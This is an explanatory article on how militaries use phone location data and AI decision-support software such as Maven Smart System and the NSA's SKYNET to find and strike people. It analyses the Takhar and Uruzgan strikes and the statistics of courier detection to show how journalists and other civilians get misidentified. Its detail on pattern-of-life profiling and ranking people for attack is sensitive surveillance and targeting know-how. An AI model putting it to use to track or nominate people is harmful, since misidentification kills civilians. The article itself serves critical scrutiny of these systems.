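# AI-assisted targeting from movement patterns, and the misidentification of journalists and other civilians

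## Pattern of life: from location records to a target

A phone that travels regularly between militant strongholds may belong to a courier or to a reporter who interviews him, since both leave nearly the same trail. Armed forces and intelligence agencies analyze phones' movements to work out who is a militant and where they can strike that person, and they now use software for much of this analysis.

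In pattern-of-life analysis, analysts build a record of a person's or place's routines by repeatedly observing location, contacts and timing. The record might show where a man sleeps, which road he takes on Thursdays and whose house he visits after dark. In *Employing ISR*, US officers Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell (2008) described how special operations forces used the method in Iraq and Afghanistan against enemies who looked like the civilians around them. Aircraft watched a suspect around the clock. Analysts noted every place he went and every person he visited, and used those visits to map his network. A reporter who visited the suspect would also have been added to the map.

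Watching people this way takes so many aircraft and so much time that a force can follow only a few people, whom other intelligence has already singled out. Finding and killing Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, took more than 600 hours of surveillance, and the officers recommended keeping three aircraft on a set of targets day and night. Phone records, by contrast, already cover most of a population, so an analyst can begin with everyone and search for suspects.

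### What each kind of data shows

Mobile operators keep a call detail record of each connection a phone makes. *A Method for Localization of Cellular Users from Call Detail Records* (Ellingson, 2025) explains that the record typically gives only the base station and the sector, which is the wedge of ground one antenna faces. An analyst can use this to draw a region where the phone could plausibly have been, but not to find its exact position. Ellingson's method bases the region's shape on the antenna's beam and its size on the average distance to the three nearest base stations in that direction. In a test on 16 sectors near Winter Garden, Florida, 1.3% of measured positions fell outside the region overall, and about 13.3% did in the worst sector. A smaller region would look more precise but miss the phone's position more often.

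Phones do not always connect to the closest tower, contrary to a common simplifying assumption. In *The fallacy of the closest antenna*, Ogulenko, Benenson and colleagues (2021) compared two Swedish volunteers' GPS tracks with their operator's records over 130 days. In at least 63% of connections, another tower was closer to the phone than the one that served it, and the average distance to the serving tower was at least 3.5 kilometres. Operators shift phones between towers to balance the load. One volunteer's home was two cells away from the tower that handled 90% of the connections made from home, so a person at home could appear in the log as being in another neighbourhood.

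Two volunteers on one network are too few to show how large the error usually is. *Crescendo* (2019), a paper on locating phones, reports much smaller median errors for the tower method, 187 metres in an urban test area and 545 metres in a rural one. But both areas covered less than a square kilometre, and even the rural one had 100 cells per square kilometre. A war zone with few working towers is probably more like the Swedish case.

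Call records also hold metadata, which is data about a communication (the time, the numbers involved, the cell tower) without its content. Metadata can show that two phones exchanged eleven calls in a week, but not whether the callers were planning an ambush or arranging an interview. A SIM card's registration also doesn't prove who is carrying the phone. Flynn and colleagues write that signals intelligence can locate a target "but may not be able to discern who it is."

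Phones calculate their own positions far more precisely, using satellites with help from nearby cell and Wi-Fi signals, and apps can pass the result on. For *Evaluating Smartphone GNSS Accuracy for Geofenced 6 GHz Operations*, Palathinkal, Nabil and colleagues (2026) collected 14,727 readings from four Android models in American cities and university towns. For one Samsung model, the median error radius was 3.8 metres while stationary outdoors, 10.3 metres while driving among the high-rises of downtown San Diego, and 41.7 metres while walking inside a Las Vegas hotel. These are the phone's own estimates at 68% confidence, so roughly one true position in three should lie outside the circle. On a crowded street, a circle with a 40-metre radius includes several households.

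Unlike phone records, video shows the person. Flynn and colleagues report that analysts who watched one man for long enough came to know his walk, his clothes, his companions and how he parked. But a drone camera covers a narrow patch of ground, so someone must first decide where to point it, and the officers conceded that video can follow a target without necessarily identifying him. Satellites cover more ground in less detail. A typical high-resolution commercial image has pixels about 30 centimetres across, which is fine enough to count vehicles but far too coarse to recognise anyone, and a satellite in low orbit stays overhead for only minutes.

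Of the sources the three officers compare, they say only human ones, such as informants, reveal what a person intends. Intent is what distinguishes the courier from the reporter. The officers' remedy was to have several sources corroborate one another, which helps only if at least one of them bears on intent. If a tower record, a GPS track and a drone video all place the same phone in the same valley, they are good evidence of where the phone was, but not of what the person carrying it intended.

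### Location data for sale

Governments can buy location records from brokers without intercepting anything. The Committee to Protect Journalists, a press-freedom organisation, traced this trade in *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (August 2026). Some of the data comes from software development kits, ready-made blocks of code that developers build into apps and that can report a phone's position. Another source is real-time bidding, the near-instant auction that runs whenever an advertisement loads. The auction broadcasts a profile of the device, often including its location, to prospective advertisers, and a company can collect those profiles without winning a bid.

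The profiles carry an advertising ID instead of a name, but the owner of a device that is at one address every night and at a newsroom every day can soon be identified. Nicolas Baudoux, a journalist at the Belgian newspaper *L'Echo*, found a colleague's movements in a free sample that covered two weeks of 2025 and held about 100 million locations from a million devices. Another free sample revealed the pattern of life, including the home, of Basma Mostafa, an Egyptian journalist in exile in Berlin, where unknown people have followed and threatened her.

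The danger to reporters extends to everyone they meet. Jack Poulson, who covers the security industry, told CPJ that a source inside a surveillance company panicked and broke off contact after realising that the company could probably see their two phones together. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that customers of the tracking product Webloc have included Hungarian intelligence and parts of the US military. Penlink, which sells Webloc, disputes Citizen Lab's findings and says that its licence forbids using the product to abuse human rights.

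Purchased location data has gaps because a phone's position is recorded only when an app collects it. Joseph Cox, a journalist who has investigated the trade for years, told CPJ that the data sometimes "isn't that good" and may need cleaning before it is useful. CPJ's cases, none of which involves an air strike, show that military and other buyers can purchase a record of a journalist's routine, and that the journalist would find no trace of the tracking on the phone.

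### Software that ranks and recommends

Armed forces turned to AI largely because nobody can read all this material. King (2024), in *Digital Targeting*, argues that they have used it mainly to process data for intelligence and targeting, and much less to automate weapons. They usually use a decision-support system, which gathers data and ranks or recommends options, while a human formally decides. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, explain that such a system may flag relevant information, forecast events such as troop movements, or recommend actions, which can include nominating targets. Unlike an autonomous weapon, which can attack without further human input, a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on its output. Requiring a human decision provides some protection, but the software's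 ranking still influences which people the analyst looks at.

The best-documented example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to bring AI to surveillance footage because drones were filming more than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analytics company Palantir replaced it. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, distinguishes Maven from Maven Smart System. Maven is the wider programme, including the computer-vision models that pick out objects in images, and Maven Smart System is the Palantir platform on which people view the results and act on them.

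The platform puts many feeds on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. When a vision model finds a possible target in drone or satellite video, the platform draws a yellow box around it, and a user can check the label. In the same program, the user can then select the target, compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch its effects. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a March 2026 demonstration in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed the first steps, turning an object on the screen into a detection in a workflow with a "left click, right click, left click."

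Use of the system has grown fast. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), it is in every US combatant command. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports a Pentagon official's figure of over 100,000 users in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January. Stanley said at the same event that the system had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, or about 340 a day. CSIS cites an assessment of earlier exercises in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as one with more than 2,000 staff did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but the figures it gives are for speed and staffing and don't include a rate of mistaken identification.

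It is harder to establish how much Maven relies on the movements of individuals. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of strikes in which the programme may have played a part, lists pattern-of-life analysis among Maven's purposes. The public demonstrations focus on objects in imagery, but a former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Stanley's demonstration did not cover everything the platform does. The official also disagreed with the many viewers who had concluded from it that AI was running the war.

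### One phone, from collection to assessment

Suppose a freelance reporter lives in a provincial town. Twice a month she drives to a valley that an armed group controls, interviews its commanders and drives home. The stages below are simplified. Blanchard and Bruun point out that in practice the phases of targeting overlap and loop back.

The mobile network automatically logs her phone's connections, and an intelligence agency's computers automatically copy the log. No one looks at her records during collection, but people decided earlier which region to cover and which phones to treat as those of known militants.

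Software then builds the pattern by inferring a home from where the phone stays at night and joining the remaining records into routes, stops and contacts. Any error in the tower data carries into the pattern, so the software may record lunch in one village as a visit to the next.

At the flagging stage, the software compares her pattern with other people's. Blanchard and Bruun note reports of systems that mark a person as a potential target when their pattern of life correlates with those of existing suspects. Hers correlates because she visits the same places as the couriers and calls some of the same numbers. Her phone number may now become a selector, an identifier that the agency monitors. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the civilian-harm monitoring group Airwars, describes a fictional attack to illustrate technology already in use. In it, a system scores residents from 1 to 10 and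 classes anyone at seven or above as a member of the enemy force. People choose the cut-off for such scores.

Target nomination is the step at which someone proposes a person or place for attack, before legal and command approval. An analyst opens the reporter's file and judges whether the evidence supports the flag. In the Airwars story, the analyst has three minutes, cannot check the machine translations, skips the remaining evidence and confirms the score. The story illustrates the danger of such a review but doesn't show how long real reviews last. The danger arises because the file consists mostly of the items that raised the score, and it will include a press card or published articles only if someone looked for them.

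A commander decides whether to approve the strike, usually with a lawyer's advice. Software may propose a weapon and estimate the damage to nearby buildings. The commander sees a summary that may reduce several uncertain inferences to one definite description, such as "courier".

The force needs the target's current position to carry out the strike. Software follows the phone, a drone finds the car, and a crew watches it and releases the weapon when ordered. The crew can confirm from the video that someone is driving the car the phone is in, but the video gives them little evidence of why she is driving it.

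In the assessment that follows, software compares images from before and after the strike, and analysts report whether the weapon hit. The reporter's phone has gone silent, which would look like success whether or not she was a courier. Flynn and colleagues instead put their main effort into studying captured documents, computers and phones and questioning detainees, which supplied leads to further targets. For that reason they normally preferred capturing a suspect to killing him. If troops seized the reporter's phone in such a raid, the original mistake could spread to her sources and the many other reporters whose numbers are in it.

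### The reporter's legal status

Journalists are civilians under the law of war. Article 79 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) gives that status to journalists on dangerous professional missions in areas of armed conflict, and accredited war correspondents who travel with an army are civilians too. Like other civilians, they lose protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Interviewing a commander, visiting his base or keeping his number does not count as direct participation. The International Committee of the Red Cross affirms in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI that the law covers all means and methods of warfare, including AI, so the same rules apply when software suggests the target. The reporter in the example was therefore a civilian throughout, including when her score crossed the threshold.

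## Identity, role and conduct: three inferences from movement

Anyone building a file on the reporter in the example would have had to answer three separate questions: whose phone it was (identity), whether that person belonged to an armed group (role), and what the person was doing at the time (conduct). Analysts use the same location data for all three, but it is much better evidence for some than for others.

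Role and conduct can each be a ground for attack under the law of war. Forces may attack a civilian for conduct when that person takes a direct part in hostilities. Role is a broader ground, since forces may attack a fighter in an organised armed group at almost any time, even when the fighter is asleep. Identity is not a ground for attack, but once analysts have a name, they can check their files for information about the person's role.

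### Identity: whose phone is this?

People's movements are so distinctive that a handful of location records can single out one person among a million. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed this in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), using fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people. Each record gave an hour and the antenna that had handled the connection. The researchers drew a few records at random from one person's trail and counted how many people in the data had been near those antennas in those hours. Four records matched only one person in 95% of cases. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018), a survey of the field, cites this uniqueness as the main reason researchers can so often identify people in supposedly anonymous location data.

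A few known places and times are enough to single out one phone user, because each rules out nearly everybody else. Suppose one user in a thousand is near a given antenna in a given hour. If people moved independently, two such points would match one user in a million, and three would match one in a billion. Real people share homes, offices and roads, so the share of users who match falls more slowly than this, but still quickly. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) tested 100,000 phone users in Japan. One known place and time singled out about 13% of them, two about 97%, and three nearly everyone.

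Movement traces remain largely unique even when the location data is coarse. In *There goes Wally* (2018), the chance that a full daily trace was unique stayed above 90% even when locations were accurate only to 5 kilometres. *Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (2017) reports that the five towers a person uses most are enough to tell more than 95% of users apart. The tower errors that Ogulenko and colleagues measured do little to reduce this uniqueness, because a phone's repeated connections to a distant mast still help distinguish it from others.

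Some people are easier to single out than others. *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (2019) describes a study of card payments in which high-income customers were 1.7 times as likely to be unique as low-income ones. The researchers guessed that this was because high-income customers visited a wider variety of shops. If so, a reporter who seldom keeps to one route should be easier to single out than most people.

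All of these studies compare records with other records. When only one trace fits the known points, the researchers still need an outside fact to attach a name to it, such as a witness's report of seeing a particular woman at one of those places. An analyst tracking a phone likewise has to link the trace to a SIM card and the SIM card to a person. The trace's uniqueness makes the first link very strong but does not strengthen the second. If a man sells his phone or lends it to his brother, the trace stays as distinctive as before but now records someone else's movements. If the analyst has the wrong name for the holder, more location points will not necessarily expose the mistake.

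#### The Takhar strike

That second link failed in Takhar province, in northern Afghanistan. On 2 September 2010, US forces attacked a car in a six-vehicle convoy from the air. The International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition, said the target was Muhammad Amin. It described him as a senior member of the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan and the province's deputy "shadow governor", a post in the Taliban's parallel administration.

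In *The Takhar attack*, a report for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, Clark (2011) concluded that the strike had instead killed Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. She interviewed survivors, Afghan officials and senior officers of the Special Forces unit responsible. Amanullah had been living openly in Kabul and had travelled north to help his nephew, Abdul Wahab Khorasani, run for parliament. Nine other campaign workers died with him.

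The blog emptywheel, in *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011), quotes Clark's account of how the mistake arose. A detainee in US custody gave information that led the unit to his relative Amin. Analysts then monitored phones to map the people around Amin, and noticed that he had been calling a number in Kabul. They came to believe that the SIM card for that number had since passed to Amin, and that he had begun to call himself "Zabet Amanullah". The number was in fact Amanullah's, and the analysts had mistaken a record of contact between two phones for evidence that one had changed owner.

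Amin later said that he and Amanullah had spoken by phone about two days before the strike. If so, the two men were using separate phones at the same time, and a record of the call could have shown the analysts that they were following somebody else. Ordinary background checks would also have shown this. Clark notes in *Afghanistan* (July 2013) that Amanullah was famous in Takhar, that the presidential palace knew him and that local media had featured him regularly during the campaign. The unit's officers told her that they "were not tracking the names" but targeting the telephones, a remark that Foust (2011) quotes in *Pretty Unreal* from the network's reply to ISAF.

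The US military has never accepted this account. ISAF Joint Command's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010) reports that a joint team with two Afghan ministries found that Amin was in the car but could not rule out civilian casualties. The team's leader, Brigadier General Luigi Scollo, called the strike "selective, surgical and legitimate". General David Petraeus, who commanded the coalition, told the US television programme *Frontline*, "We didn't think; in this case, with respect, we knew" (Bailey 2011, *General David Petraeus*). He cited days of continuous surveillance and other intelligence that he did not describe. In May 2011 a NATO spokesman told NPR that the dead man was Muhammad Amin, "also known as Zabet Amanullah" (WEKU 2011).

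The public evidence overwhelmingly supports Clark's account. Michael Semple, a researcher at Harvard, found Amin alive in Pakistan and interviewed him, and Clark checked Amin's life story against what the Special Forces and two independent sources had told her. The military's secret file may contain more than its officers have said. But the evidence they described, days of tracking a car along remote roads, would have looked the same whichever man was in it. Habib Rahman, who lost five relatives in the strike, later asked the High Court in London to examine whether a British police agency had helped to compile the target list. *The Takhar Case* (Clark, 2014) reports that a judge dismissed his claim because there was too little evidence of the agency's involvement, so the case did not settle the matter.

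### Role: does this person belong to an armed group?

Nine of the ten men who died in Takhar were not on any target list. Clark found that the unit had assumed they were fighters because they were travelling with a man it took for a commander. She asked whether the military considered being close to a listed target enough to turn a presumed civilian into a presumed combatant. ISAF had also said that some passengers were carrying weapons, but this would be weak evidence that they were fighters in a country at war, where a candidate's guards might well be armed.

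The unit made that inference in passing, but it is the entire basis for a signature strike, which is an attack on unidentified people because their behaviour matches a pattern associated with militants. UCLA International Institute (2013), reporting a lecture by the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, contrasts these with "personality" strikes, which target identified people. In a personality strike, the evidence of the target's role is already in a file, so the location data only has to lead to the right person. Without a name there is no file, so the attackers have to infer from behaviour that the people are fighters.

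The geographer Derek Gregory argued in *Targeted killings and signature strikes* (Geographical Imaginations, 2012) that such attacks often followed long observation of a pattern of life, rather than being sudden reactions to a threat. The US National Security Agency relied on the same idea when it tried searching in Pakistan for unknown people who moved like known couriers.

Heller estimated that signature strikes made up the great majority of US drone attacks. An abstract in *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012) cites a 2010 Reuters report that only 8% of the 500 "militants" killed by drones since 2008 were senior figures. This supports the estimate only indirectly, since US agencies may have known the names of some junior fighters too.

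#### Heller's sorting of signatures

In *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, Heller (2013) examined what each signature reportedly used by US officials would prove if the observations were accurate. To justify an attack in an armed conflict, a signature has to show that the target is either a fighting member of an organised armed group or a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities.

People who are planning attacks, moving weapons for an armed group or handling explosives are lawful targets whoever they are. Heller also accepted presence in an al-Qaeda compound or training camp as a sufficient signature. He rejected others, such as being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity or associating with known militants, because they do not make someone a lawful target even when the observations are accurate. He thought a third group might be lawful with further evidence, such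 as armed men travelling towards a battle, or "facilitators", whose help to an armed group may or may not amount to fighting. Outside an armed conflict, human rights law applies instead, and he concluded that most signature strikes would violate it.

Movement data is best at detecting the signatures on Heller's list that Heller rejected. Phone records can readily show that a man lives in a certain valley and keeps meeting people whom an agency already suspects, but not that he is handling explosives or has rifles in his car. Presence in a camp is the partial exception, because a phone's location can show that someone entered a known compound, though that person can also be a reporter, a doctor or a relative.

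A person can work for an armed group and still be a civilian. Clark's 2014 article quotes guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross that recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists remain civilians unless their function also includes taking a direct part in hostilities. A financier's phone might appear at the same houses as a commander's every week. An analyst who inferred from this that the financier worked for the group would be right, but an attack on him could still be unlawful.

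Michael Hayden, who directed the CIA from 2006 to 2009, has defended the strikes. In an interview in PBS's *The privacy vs security battle reignited*, the host read out his claim that the intelligence behind them had "multiple threads and deep history" and was "near encyclopedic". Hayden also confirmed that he had written about a case in which the Americans got "the wrong one-legged guy". A deep history that includes informants or intercepted conversations may well show what someone does for a group. But if it consists mainly of visits and calls, more records only make analysts surer that the visits and calls took place.

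The Obama administration's way of counting the dead made errors about role hard to detect. Citing several officials, the New York Times reported that the administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths (quoted by Heller in *Signature Strikes*, Opinio Juris, 2012). The report described a method of counting casualties, not a rule for choosing targets. A force that counts this way will record few mistakes, because an unknown man's death counts as a success unless somebody investigates him.

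### Conduct: what is the person doing now?

An attack based on conduct does not require the target's name or a file on them, but someone has to interpret what the target is doing. On 21 February 2010, in Uruzgan province in southern Afghanistan, US helicopters fired on three vehicles carrying passengers from poor villages in neighbouring Daikundi, killing up to 23 civilians. US Special Forces and Afghan troops operating in the village of Khod believed the vehicles were bringing Taliban fighters to attack them.

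The decision is unusually well documented. The Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011) presents the official record of the radio and cockpit conversations, which the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. A Predator drone crew in Nevada, video analysts ("screeners") in Florida, the crew of an AC-130 gunship and the unit on the ground tracked the convoy for more than four hours. In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, Gregory reconstructed the last part of the night from the transcript and the military's investigation file. The table shows some of what the drone crew saw and how they interpreted it.

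| Time | What was on the screen | How the crew read it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 05:34 | Cold patches on the passengers' chests in the infrared image | Weapons wrapped in clothing to hide them |
| 05:37 | A child helping men to load a car | A sign that the child was "guilty" |
| 05:41 | Movement among people in the back of the pick-up | A struggle, perhaps with human shields |
| 06:17 | Passengers stopping for the dawn prayer | Something the Taliban do before an attack |
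| Minutes later | A warm spot in the back of the truck | The men's guns |

An observation is evidence of hostility only if hostile people are more likely than others to produce it. Statisticians divide the first likelihood by the second to get the likelihood ratio, then multiply the earlier odds by it. Suppose the crew thought the odds of an attack were even. If nine in ten Taliban convoys stop for dawn prayers, and nine in ten convoys of devout villagers do the same, the ratio is one and the odds should stay even. The sensor operator's remark, "I mean, seriously, that's what they do," was true of the Taliban but also of nearly everybody else in the province.

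The crew took a possible rifle as a sign of hostile intent, and when they could see no weapons, they inferred that the men were hiding them. Since they counted both observations as evidence against the men, looking for weapons could not help them judge whether the men were hostile.

The crew also accepted reports of a weapon more readily than reports of children. At 05:34 the pilot promptly passed on the screeners' sighting of a possible weapon. When the screeners reported first one child and then two, the sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to identify children than rifles. He relayed the report, but as two "possible" children. Later the screeners identified an adolescent, and the sensor operator replied that teenagers can fight.

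The people on the ground had some reasons for alarm. Gregory reports that the Afghan soldiers in Khod, who knew the area, said nobody drove down from there at night with lights on. The screeners also reported possible weapons. But the ground commander could not see the convoy and relied on what the crew told him by radio. At 05:45 his air controller reported a precautionary request for air support, the kind made before any fighting begins. By the time it reached the helicopter crews, it had become a report of troops already in a fight. Soon after the prayer stop, the vehicles were still six or seven kilometres from the nearest coalition soldiers, and no one in them had fired.

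Major General Timothy McHale investigated the strike for the US military. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), he found that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. The Press Herald reported that the helicopter crews stopped firing after their first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing and realised that women were probably present. A US spokesman, Rear Admiral Gregory Smith, said that the drone operators could see only the people in the back of the pick-up, and that they "did not report the ambiguity" of what they were watching.

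The people who made these misreadings were all watching live video, which shows far more than phone records do. A phone trace of the same journey would have shown a slow trip through the night, a few halts and a gradual approach to Khod, but not the prayer or the children, whom the screeners noticed. The US military mistook civilians for enemies again in Kabul in 2021. It first announced that a drone strike had killed a suicide bomber, but later acknowledged that all the dead were civilians, as PBS NewsHour's *Pentagon admits error in U.S. drone strike that killed 10 civilians* reports.

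### A precise location and an uncertain target

The strongest inference from movement is that a phone tracked today is the same one an agency was following last week. Identifying who is carrying it is less certain and usually requires evidence besides location. Inferences about that person's role are weaker still, because civilians have many reasons to visit fighters. Inferences about conduct are the weakest, because a driver going to a wedding moves in much the same way as one going to an ambush.

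Accurate tracking does little to make up for uncertainty about who is carrying a phone and whether that person is a fighter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a force is 99.9% sure that it is following the right phone, 85% sure who is carrying it, and 80% sure that this person, if correctly named, is a fighter. Suppose also that anyone else carrying the phone would be a civilian. The chance that the force is about to attack a fighter is 0.999 × 0.85 × 0.80, or about 68%. If the force were only 95% sure of the phone, the chance would be about 65%, just three percentage points lower. Even with the better tracking, roughly one strike in three would kill a civilian.

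Hayden did not make these distinctions in his best-known remark on the subject. In a debate at Johns Hopkins University in April 2014, the law professor David Cole quoted Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, as saying that metadata "absolutely tells you everything about somebody's life". Just Security's *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA* records Hayden's reply: "We kill people based on metadata." ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014) explains that the debate was about the NSA's mass surveillance and its threat to privacy. Baker was largely right about privacy, since a few records can expose where someone sleeps and whom they meet. But data that reveals enough to violate a person's privacy can still be too little to show that the person is a fighter, and it is unclear from Hayden's remark what other evidence the agencies required.

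People mistake success at tracking for success at identification partly because both concern "the target", which can mean the phone, the man carrying it or the commander named in the file. Scollo defended the Takhar intelligence as "extremely accurate", citing how it had followed Amin's car along remote roads. That supports his claim only if the man in the car was Amin. Petraeus's days of surveillance have the same gap. They made it more certain that the aircraft would hit the right car, so everyone involved could reasonably grow more confident without anyone having checked that the man inside was Amin.

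An early mistake also changes how people read later evidence. The news that the Takhar convoy had belonged to an election campaign strongly suggested that the unit had followed the wrong man. But ISAF's investigators reviewed the video and noted that they could see no campaign material on the outside of the car. Scollo said the remaining question was why an election official or candidate "was traveling with a known terrorist".

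## Similarity: searching for people who move like known couriers

In Takhar and Uruzgan, US forces started from a phone or a convoy they already suspected. In 2012 the US National Security Agency (NSA) tested a search that started from tens of millions of phones in Pakistan. Its analysts knew of a few phones they believed al-Qaeda couriers used, and they wanted software to rank the rest by how closely they resembled those few. A phone near the top of the ranking probably belonged to a television journalist.

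The agency called the programme SKYNET. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about it, and The Intercept, an American news site, published two sets of slides in May 2015. The experiment appears in the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a presentation dated 5 June and subtitled "Courier Detection via Machine Learning". Slides leave out much that a scientific paper would include, so the analysts may have handled some steps properly without mentioning them.

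Couriers mattered because al-Qaeda's leaders avoided phones and sent messages by hand. US forces had killed Osama bin Laden about a year earlier. The Intercept reports that the CIA had found his hiding place by using phone calling patterns to track a courier.

### From call records to features

The analysts asked whether they could use only phone metadata to find selectors that "behave similarly" to "a handful of courier selectors". They chose not to use call chaining, which follows calls from a suspect to the suspect's contacts and then to those contacts' contacts, so a phone could score highly even if it had never connected to a suspect's phone. The search covered every selector seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million. The number of people was probably smaller, since many people own more than one SIM card.

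The other presentation, *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics*, which The Intercept published in 2015, describes the wider programme. The agency acquired bulk call records from major Pakistani telephone companies, though the slides do not make clear how. Analysts could then search for people who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and see whom they had called on arrival and who else had been near the same tower. They could also look for people who only received calls, often switched off their phones, or frequently changed SIM cards or handsets. A courier might do these things to avoid surveillance, but a reporter might do them to protect a source, and someone short of money may receive calls but seldom make any.

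In searches like these, a person decides beforehand what looks suspicious, but in the courier experiment the analysts had software learn this from examples. The software first reduced each phone's records to 80 features, numbers that each describe one aspect of how someone uses a phone, such as how many different cell towers it had connected to or its average number of incoming calls a day. The couriers' phones had used more towers than typical Pakistani phones, and the analysts concluded that couriers travel more. The tower count is a rough measure of travel, since a phone can switch towers even when it stays in one place.

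Before building a detector, the analysts checked whether the features separated al-Qaeda's phones from other people's. They used hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar phones into small groups and then joins similar groups into larger ones. According to the analysts, the al-Qaeda phones "mostly" stayed together, but phones from the general population were scattered among them.

### From an average courier to a random forest

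The first detector scored phones by how close they were to the average courier's. It averaged each feature over the known couriers' phones to find the centroid, the point in the middle of the group, and measured how far every other phone lay from it. Suppose there were only two features, and the average courier used 40 towers a month and made two calls a day. A phone with 38 towers and three calls would score high, and one with five towers and 20 calls would score low. The real detector used many more features.

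The analysts had seven courier phones for the test, each recorded as a phone number paired with the identity number of a SIM card. They held out one pair, computed the centroid from the other six, and checked how high the held-out pair scored, then repeated this for each of the seven pairs. This procedure, called cross-validation, tests a detector on cases that were not used to build it. For comparison, the analysts scored randomly chosen Pakistani selectors, which they assumed were all "nontargets".

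The analysts measured each detector's miss rate, the share of real couriers it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate, the share of everyone else it flags. Lowering the score needed for a flag reduces misses but adds false alarms, so neither rate is very informative alone. The analysts compared the detectors at the setting where each missed half of the known couriers.

At that setting, the centroid detector wrongly flagged 20% of the random phones when it used all the features. It wrongly flagged 43% when it used only the features labelled "outgoing", which presumably came from the calls and messages a phone sent. Picking phones at random would have flagged 50%.

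Earlier experiments had looked better, with an equal error rate (the point at which the miss rate and false alarm rate are the same) of 10–20%. Performance became "much worse" when the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had been in Pakistan, had not left the region and did not belong to the "Five Eyes" countries (the US and its four closest intelligence partners). The couriers were the same, so the change came from the comparison group. A false alarm rate measured on one population can greatly underestimate the rate in another, particularly one whose members travel as much as couriers do.

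The analysts then replaced the centroid with a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a phone, such as whether it used more than 30 towers and made fewer than two calls a day, and then classifies it as a courier's or not. The software builds each tree from a different random part of the training data, and a phone's score is typically the share of trees that classify it as a courier's.

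The random forest's false alarm rate was 0.18%, again with half of the known couriers missed. It may have done so much better because it can learn that a combination of features matters even when each is unremarkable alone, and because it doesn't rely on couriers resembling their average. The clustering chart labelled some al-Qaeda phones "local" and others "remote" communications, and an average of two unlike groups may resemble neither.

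To get more examples of couriers for the last version, the analysts searched Anchory, a store of intelligence reports, for reports containing the word "courier" and a code that apparently belonged to an NSA office. They collected the phone numbers in those reports and kept only the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. With these added to the training data, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

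| Training data | Detector and features | False alarm rate at 50% miss rate | Mean reciprocal rank | Already under surveillance in top 500 | Already under surveillance in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random choice | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Known couriers | Centroid, all features | 20% | 1/18,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Known couriers | Centroid, outgoing features | 43% | 1/27,000 | Not given | Not given |
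| Known couriers | Random forest, outgoing features | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Known couriers and numbers from reports | Random forest, outgoing features | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

The first two measures come from tests on 100,000 selectors, and the last two from running the detectors on all 55 million.

The analysts calculated the mean reciprocal rank by dividing one by each held-out courier's place in the ranking and averaging the results. A courier in first place contributes 1, one in tenth place 0.1, and one in thousandth place 0.001. By this measure, the extra training data made the forest slightly worse. Because the measure depends mainly on the best-placed couriers, the extra examples seem to have moved the middle-ranked courier up while pushing the leading ones down a few places. The analysts' closing slide lists a false alarm rate of 0.008% and a mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10,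 which are the best results from two different detectors.

### Eight phones and seven couriers

In a test on 100,000 selectors, a false positive rate of 0.008% amounts to eight phones, and the earlier rate of 0.18% to 180. The 0.008% figure is imprecise, because another random sample of the same size could easily have produced five false positives or eleven. Even so, a fall from 180 to eight is much too large to be chance, and the final detector clearly separated the known couriers from most of the random sample. The rate may still be too high, since it implies thousands of false positives among 55 million phones.

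The miss rate is much less certain because it rests on seven pairs. Half of seven is not a whole number, so the analysts presumably set the threshold near the score of the middle pair. If they did, and if the seven were a random draw from all couriers, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate at that threshold would run from about 18% to 82%.

There may also have been fewer than seven couriers. A pair is a SIM card and a number, and the NSA treated frequent SIM swapping as typical of the people it was looking for. If two pairs belonged to one man, training on one and testing on the other would have made the test too easy, because the training data would already have included his movements.

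The random selectors raise a similar problem. The analysts trained the forest on 100,000 of them as examples of ordinary Pakistanis, and they also report results for 100,000 test selectors. If these were the same phones, the forest had already been trained to class each of them as innocent, and the false alarm rate on new phones would be higher, perhaps much higher. This objection doesn't apply if the test phones were different.

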